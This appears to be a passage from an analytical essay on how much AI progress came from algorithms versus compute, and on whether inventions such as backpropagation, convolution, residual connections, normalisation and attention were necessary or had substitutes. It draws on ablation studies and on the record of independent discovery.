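Such shares are hard to assign when a method works better at a larger scale. Suppose that compute grows 100-fold, and that a new method saves a factor of 2 at the old scale but a factor of 20 at the new one. Together, the two changes are worth 100 × 20 = 2,000 times the original compute, or about 11 doublings. The credit depends on which change comes first:

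| Order | Doublings from the method | Doublings from scale | The method's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method first | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Scale first | 4.3 | 6.6 | 39% |

Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a technique from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could be made. Here it would credit the method with 24%. The average is fair in a sense, but it does not describe anything that happened, and it hides that most of the gain needed both changes. This problem arises in practice, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes close to 90% of measured gains (counted in doublings) to methods that save more at larger scales. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that treating better methods and more compute as interchangeable is safe only if the gains do not depend on scale.

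Asking only how fast each input grew avoids this difficulty. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the yearly growth at 1.5-fold for compute per dollar, 2.5-fold for spending on hardware and threefold for algorithms, which multiply to about 11-fold. Counted in doublings, cheaper hardware supplied 17% of the growth, spending 38% and algorithms 45%. If algorithms improved only 1.6-fold a year, their share would be 26%, and at tenfold it would be 64%. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives fivefold growth in training compute and two- to sixfold gains in efficiency, which puts the algorithms' share between 30% and 53%.

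These figures also pose a problem for the hardware forecasters, because falling prices, the trend Moravec and Kurzweil projected, contributed the least of the three. Companies reached today's scale mainly by spending far more, which neither man's method would have predicted. AI Impacts reports that Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>17</sup> computations per second in the early 2030s. That is about a thousand times the speed of the 2025 graphics card, and at a growth rate of 1.5-fold a year, closing the gap would take 17 years.

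A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how much less progress the field would have made over the previous decade with half as much of one input, something growth rates do not show. Respondents had published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The inputs were researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computing, work on larger training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms. Respondents estimated that halving any of these would have substantially reduced progress, and that halving the fall in computing costs would have had the largest effect or close to it.

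Their answers are opinions about how a past decade would have gone under different conditions, which nobody can test. The inputs also overlap, because funding pays for computers and researchers invent the algorithms. Anyone who thinks cheap computing helps people find better methods also has to decide whether they would have found fewer if computing had been more expensive that decade. Still, few people working in AI seem to have thought that either hardware or software alone was holding it back.

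## Were deep learning's main inventions necessary, or would others have served?

Overall rates of progress don't show whether AI needed any particular idea. If a few key inventions had no substitutes, the software objection is fairly strong, because a single missing idea could have held up the whole field. If other methods would have given the same results, the timing of each invention mattered much less.

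An invention's compute multiplier is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed for a given result. An invention is necessary if no other method reaches the result at any feasible cost. It is helpful if the best substitute costs several times as much, and interchangeable if the substitute costs about the same. A multiplier also converts into time. If training compute grows by a factor *g* each year, doing without a method that saves a factor *m* causes a delay of

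ln *m* / ln *g* years.

If compute grows fourfold a year, roughly the recent rate, a tenfold saving in compute is equivalent to about 1.7 years of growth (ln 10 / ln 4), and a thousandfold saving to about 5 years. If compute grew only because hardware got cheaper, by 1.5-fold a year, a field without the tenfold saving would need about 5.7 years to make up for it.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

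In 2022, Karpathy rebuilt a small network from 1989 that read handwritten digits from American postal codes, then improved it with later methods. The original had 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. It took three days to train on a Sun workstation, while the copy took 90 seconds on a laptop. The original images seem to be lost, so Karpathy used similar ones from a later collection. His copy misread 4.09% of the test digits, compared with 5% for the original.

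| Methods, each added to those above | Test error |
|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% |
| An error measure designed for choosing among categories | 4.38% |
| AdamW, which adjusts the size of the training steps for each parameter | 3.59% |
| Extra training images, made by shifting the originals by up to a pixel | 2.19% |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a simpler function in each unit | 1.59% |
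| About seven times as many original images | 1.25% |

Before Karpathy added more data, 33 years of new methods had removed about 60% of the errors. Part of that gain came from compute, because the improved version took almost four times as long to train. Karpathy also judged every change on the same test images, which probably made the gain look slightly larger than it was. With the 1989 methods, the larger set of images cut the error to 2.74%, a reduction over half as large as the one from the new methods.

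The later methods helped here, but the network already worked without them. But this experiment can't settle whether large networks need such methods. Karpathy pointed out that several famous inventions, including residual connections and normalisation, matter only in much bigger networks than this one.

### Backpropagation

The 1989 network and today's language models both learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each parameter contributed to an error. An early parameter affects the error only through the layers after it, so its effect is a product of the effects along the way. For a parameter *w* in the first of three layers, whose outputs are *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> and *h*<sub>3</sub>, the effect on the error *E* is

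∂*E*/∂*w* = ∂*E*/∂*h*<sub>3</sub> × ∂*h*<sub>3</sub>/∂*h*<sub>2</sub> × ∂*h*<sub>2</sub>/∂*h*<sub>1</sub> × ∂*h*<sub>1</sub>/∂*w*.

Backpropagation calculates these factors from the output back towards the input. Parameters in the same layer share most of the product, so the program calculates the shared part once and reuses it. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards, however many parameters there are.

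The simplest alternative to backpropagation is to change one parameter slightly, run the network again and see whether the error went down. For nanochat, every training step would take 561 million forward runs, one for each parameter. Backpropagation uses only as much compute as about three forward runs, or about 190 million times less.

It takes much less computation to change all the parameters at random, many times over, and move towards the changes that worked best. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari games this way. They needed three to ten times as much game play as a standard method that used backpropagation. On handwritten digits, OpenAI found that the random method could be up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. Another group of methods sends error signals back through separate connections, which a brain could more plausibly do. These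 methods work fairly well on small problems, but in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that they did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

Backpropagation is therefore the invention most likely to have been necessary. A good substitute may exist, because brains learn and nobody has shown that they use backpropagation. In 1998 Bostrom hoped that AI would move to learning rules closer to the brain's, but it has not, and large language models still learn by backpropagation.

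### Convolution

A convolutional network checks for the same small pattern at every position in an image. In the 1989 digit reader, one group of units formed an 8 by 8 grid, and each unit took its input from a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Connecting all 64 units separately to all 256 pixels would take 16,384 weights. Convolution uses the same 25 weights for every unit, so a stroke learned in one corner can be recognised everywhere. This made it possible to learn from a few thousand examples. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (LeCun et al., 1989) describes the network's design as highly constrained and made specifically for the task.

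For images, the main substitute is the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and treats them much as a language model treats words. It assumes less about images than a convolutional network does, so it has to learn more from data. The first version, in 2020, did worse than good convolutional networks when trained on about a million images and better when trained on 300 million. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that transformers outperform ResNets, the usual convolutional networks, by a significant margin on larger datasets.

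Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, suspected that these comparisons were unfair because many used a convolutional design from 2015. They trained a newer convolutional network, NFNet, on about 4 billion labelled images. The vision transformers in the table trained on a similar collection of 3 billion. All the networks then trained further on ImageNet. Training time is in core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and the transformers' times are estimates.

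| Network | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Core-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.4% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

NFNet's small advantage depends on the chip. Smith and colleagues estimate that on the previous generation of TPUs, NFNet would take about 250,000 core-hours, compared with 210,000 for the first transformer in the table and 230,000 for the second. If compute grows fourfold a year, a month or two of growth covers a difference of 10% to 20%, so convolutional networks and transformers are interchangeable for this task. Convolution is more valuable when labelled images are scarce, as they were in 1989.

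### Residual connections and normalisation

By 2015, researchers knew that deeper networks could do more but had trouble training them. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft found that a plain network with 56 layers did worse than one with 20, even on its training images. One possible cause is that the product in the backpropagation formula can shrink the error signal. If each of 50 layers multiplies the signal by 0.8, only about 0.000014 of it (0.8<sup>50</sup>) reaches the first layer.

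A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

output = *x* + *f*(*x*).

The derivative is now 1 + *f*′(*x*), so even a layer that contributes nothing passes the error signal back at full strength. Each layer only has to learn a correction to what it receives. Kaiming He and colleagues trained networks with 152 layers this way and won the 2015 ImageNet contest.

Other methods can do much of the same job. Highway networks, which appeared seven months before He's residual networks, also let a layer's input bypass the layer, but with adjustable gates controlling how much got through. They did about as well on ImageNet. Researchers can also remove the bypass and choose starting parameters that keep signals from growing or fading. In 2023 Bobby He, James Martens and colleagues trained language transformers with neither residual connections nor normalisation, and matched the standard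 design after about five times as many training steps. By that measure, residual connections and normalisation together give the same benefit as a little over a year of compute growth at fourfold a year.

Normalisation keeps the numbers inside a network in a manageable range. The version most transformers originally used, layer normalisation, takes the list of numbers that represents a token and calculates

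*y* = γ × (*x* − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β.

ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and training sets γ and β. The fraction turns both (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) into about (−1.2, 0, 1.2), so later layers receive similar values even if an earlier layer starts producing much larger ones. Many researchers believed that large networks could not train well without some such step.

*Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaced it with a function called Dynamic Tanh:

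*y* = γ × tanh(α*x*) + β.

Tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens at −1 and 1, and training sets α. The function handles each number separately, without calculating a mean or a variance. If α is 0.5, it turns (10, 20, 30) into three values very close to 1, so it is not the same operation as normalisation. Transformers that use it still perform about as well as those that use normalisation, and sometimes better. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) searched through many functions of this type and found one, Derf, that beat layer normalisation at recognising and generating images and at modelling speech and DNA. NFNet, the convolutional network that matched vision transformers, also works without normalisation, by limiting the size of the training steps.

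Several alternatives can therefore replace normalisation, but removing it without a replacement can make training fail, because large networks need some way to keep their signals stable.

### Attention

Before transformers, most language networks were recurrent, with a fixed-size memory that they updated after each token. The most successful type was long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. These networks had trouble with long texts because everything they might need later had to fit in the memory. They were also slow to train because they had to process each text's tokens one at a time and so couldn't make full use of graphics chips.

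Attention lets a network look back at earlier tokens directly. From each token, the network calculates three lists of numbers. The query describes what the token is looking for, the key describes what the token offers to others, and the value holds the information it passes on. With one row for each token in the tables *Q*, *K* and *V*, and *d* numbers in each key, the formula is

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*<sup>T</sup> / √*d*) *V*.

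*QK*<sup>T</sup> contains a score for how well each query matches each key. Dividing by √*d* stops the scores from growing just because the keys are longer. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In "The cup fell off the table and it broke", the query for "it" might score 2 against "cup", 1 against "table" and 0 against "fell". If we ignore the other words, the weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so "it" takes most of its information from "cup".

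During training, a transformer can calculate attention for all the tokens in a text at once, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs of tokens to compare, and a text of a million tokens has about 500 billion.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the same text, in passages of 1,024 tokens. LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones, as this account predicts. By contrast, the exact shape of a transformer hardly mattered. One with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the error of one with 48 narrower layers.

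Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, compared ten designs by training more than 100 models with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. Several designs matched or beat the ordinary transformer at small sizes, but none improved faster than the transformer with added compute. Moving up one size from medium reduced the transformer's prediction error by 8.4%, but reduced the error of Performer, which uses an approximation of attention that takes less compute, by only 2.7%. When a convolutional design tripled in size, its score on answering questions about a passage fell from 76.3 to 72.9, while the transformer's rose from 88.6 to 89.5. The comparison may favour the transformer somewhat, because every design used a training procedure developed for a transformer. But it shows that a substitute that works at one scale can fail at another.

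Newer substitutes have done better. Many of them start by removing the softmax. Attention then adds up the earlier values *v*<sub>*i*</sub>, each weighted by how well its key *k*<sub>*i*</sub> matches the query *q*, and the sum can be rearranged:

Σ (*q* · *k*<sub>*i*</sub>) *v*<sub>*i*</sub> = (Σ *v*<sub>*i*</sub>*k*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>T</sup>) *q*.

The part in brackets on the right is a table of fixed size. The network can add each new token to the table and then discard the token, so the computation grows in proportion to the sequence length instead of its square. This makes the method, known as linear attention, a kind of recurrent network. Unlike the older LSTM, it can process many tokens at once during training.

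xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM, uses a memory of this type with gates that control what it keeps. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared it with a transformer of the same design as Meta's Llama 2, in 672 training runs with up to 7 billion parameters. xLSTM predicted text better at every level of compute they tried. Their explanation is that its memory costs less to run than attention, which leaves more compute for a larger network. Several of the researchers, including Hochreiter, work at NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM, and the Llama 2 design was two years old by then.

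A model can predict text well on average and still fail to recall a particular detail. A memory of *b* bits has only 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible states, so no network with a fixed memory can reproduce every text longer than its memory can hold. This is one reason companies have usually replaced most of the attention in a model but not all of it. AI21's Jamba (2024) kept attention in one of every eight layers, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot's Kimi Linear (both 2025) kept it in one of every four. MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of its first large model, but returned to full attention for its M2 model in October 2025 after finding that the mixed design was weaker at multi-step reasoning.

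Researchers can now replace most attention layers with substitutes that need about the same compute or less. The remaining layers are harder to replace, and these later designs don't show how the field would have managed with only the LSTMs it had in 2017.

### One large gain and many small ones

Hans Gundlach and colleagues measured that gap in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributed. They ran these on a small transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The table shows how much less compute the model needed to reach a fixed error with the newer version of each part.

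| Newer part | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, a better way to represent the order of the words | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a different function inside the units | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler form of normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedules for the size of the training steps | Under 1.05 |

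If these savings were independent, all of them except AdamW's would multiply to 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues put the older versions back all at once, the network needed only 1.33 times as much compute. (A different way of reading the training curves gives 2.7.) They compare this with fitting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Swapping one part at a time therefore exaggerates how much each contributed. This makes the small inventions look even more replaceable than they do in the table.

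The change from LSTMs to transformers was much more valuable, and its value grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained both at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the part of the error that better training can remove. With *C* operations of training compute, the fitted errors are

modern transformer: 86.2 × *C*<sup>−0.093</sup>

LSTM: 39.7 × *C*<sup>−0.067</sup>.

The transformer's error falls faster, so its multiplier grows in proportion to *C* raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the multiplier.

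| Where they compared the two | Transformer's multiplier | Delay at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| An easy target in the experiments | 7.9 | 1.5 years |
| A harder target | 29 | 2.4 years |
| Compute levels of 2017, extrapolated | 77 | 3.1 years |
| Compute levels of 2023, extrapolated | 352 | 4.2 years |

These multipliers measure how much less compute a transformer would need to match an LSTM. For a field that never found the transformer, the more relevant question is how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer. Based on the fitted curve for a transformer with older parts, an LSTM would need about 1.2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations to match GPT-3, some 4,000 times as many as GPT-3's training took. If compute grew fourfold a year, this would have delayed GPT-3's level of performance from 2020 to 2026.

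All the large figures depend on a long extrapolation. The biggest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all methods together produced a 3,360-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. When they raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, that estimate ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale transformers than into learning how to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

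The transformer supplies 72% of that 3,360-fold total, counted in doublings. Another 16% comes from a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it trains on. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using a tenfold increase in compute for a network five times as large and only twice as much text. A DeepMind team found in 2022 that the two should grow at about the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from this change at 3.7-fold for 2023 compute levels, though they don't know how many developers had followed the earlier advice. The gain came from correcting a mistake that any laboratory could have found by carefully repeating the measurements.

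Everything else comes to 12%, most of it from mixture-of-experts, a design that divides a network into many parts and uses only a few for each token. The researchers counted this as a twofold saving at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other studies that estimated the saving at sevenfold and twentyfold for large networks and found that it grows with compute. If those studies are right, mixture-of-experts is one of the few large gains.

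A single invention of this kind can look like a steady stream of inventions. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers seems to gain 63% in efficiency every year when compared with an LSTM, but in Gundlach and colleagues' model it is always exactly twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. The yearly gain over the LSTM comes entirely from running the same idea with more compute.

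Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han also found small gains from the inventions that followed the transformer. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, they combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, switching from GPT-2's recipe to the newest one was worth a 3.7-fold increase in compute, while switching from the old text to the newest was worth a 12-fold increase. They measured this with ten fairly easy tests, and the results were noisy enough that one newer recipe scored worse than GPT-2's.

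Patel and Han think the recipes still mattered, mainly because they made large amounts of compute usable at all. Training a big network can fail in ways that training a small one doesn't, such as by becoming unstable or running out of memory. A compute multiplier measured on a small network doesn't include the benefit of preventing these failures. The small gains are therefore good evidence that no single refinement was necessary, but weaker evidence that developers could have skipped them all.

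### Independent discovery

If several people find an idea separately at about the same time, the field would probably have had it soon even without any one of them. The gap between the first discovery and the next gives a rough idea of the delay. Several of deep learning's main inventions have such a record:

- **Backpropagation:** Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed using it for them in his work of 1974 to 1982. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described versions in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it popular in 1986.
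- **Convolution:** Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with repeated local detectors in the late 1970s. Alex Waibel and colleagues applied shared weights to speech in 1987, two years before LeCun's digit reader.
- **Bypassing layers:** Highway networks appeared in May 2015 and residual networks in December.
- **Attention:** Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues published it for translation in September 2014. Two other groups, at Facebook and DeepMind, published networks that looked things up in a memory in a similar way in October.

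This evidence is limited because people who work on the same problems read the same papers, so their discoveries are only partly independent. Bryn Mawr College (2025), for instance, traces both Fukushima's networks and LeCun's to the same studies of the visual cortex. Historians also notice repeated discoveries more easily than ideas that only one person ever had. Still, gaps of one month and seven months make it hard to argue that these inventions needed a rare genius.

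Backpropagation is a different case, because the idea existed for about 16 years before many neural network researchers used it. During those years, few people in the field recognised its value, and it was hard to see on the computers they had.

Gundlach and colleagues' curves suggest that the transformer would have been similarly hard to appreciate on early machines. The fitted curves for the transformer and the LSTM cross at about 10<sup>13</sup> operations, below which the LSTM does at least as well. A 1-MIPS computer would need more than three months to perform that many operations. The crossing point is far below the range of the experiments, so it is only a rough indication, but a researcher in the 1980s who thought of the transformer might well have tested it and given it up.

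Forethought applies the same reasoning to later years. As compute grows, a method whose advantage increases with scale becomes harder to miss. By 2026 even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, so the idea would probably not have stayed undiscovered for long. The six-year delay for GPT-3 is more of an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that nobody finds the transformer or any other improvement on the LSTM in the meantime.

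### A few ideas or many?

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the missing software to the step from LSTM to transformer, which combined several changes. Their transformer had many layers, attention, residual connections and normalisation, while their LSTM had one layer and none of the other three. The 72% is for the whole combination, and most of its components have substitutes. Both networks used backpropagation, so the comparison doesn't measure its contribution, although it is the invention that would be hardest to replace.

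Training large networks requires an efficient way to work out how much each weight contributed to an error, and backpropagation is the only method known to work well at this scale. Large networks also need ways to keep signals stable through many layers and to use distant parts of a text, but researchers have found several solutions to each of these problems. Most of the remaining refinements reduce the compute needed by less than a factor of two, equivalent to under six months of progress if compute grows fourfold a year, and their gains partly overlap.

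However, many of the substitutes that work today benefited from hindsight. According to *SCALAR* (2025), Dynamic Tanh came from plotting what normalisation layers do inside trained transformers and noticing that the curves were S-shaped. The memory in xLSTM stores keys and values, as attention does. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a convolutional network that competes with vision transformers. Researchers had studied many of its design choices separately over the previous decade, but hadn't combined them until transformers began to overtake convolutional networks. It is much easier to design a substitute for something that already works, so an easy substitute in 2025 doesn't show that researchers could have found one in 2015.

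The best evidence on whether an invention was necessary comes from rivals that appeared before or alongside it, such as highway networks. Another example is a convolutional translation system that Facebook researchers published in May 2017, a month before the transformer. Like the transformer, it processed all the words of a sentence at once, which solved the problem of slow training. In English-to-German translation, the smaller of the two original transformers scored 27.3 on the standard measure of quality, and the Facebook system scored 25.2 with about three times as much training compute. Losing the transformer in 2017 would therefore have delayed progress in translation by perhaps a year or two. The delay would probably have lengthened later, because the convolutional language networks that Tay and colleagues tested stopped improving as they got larger.
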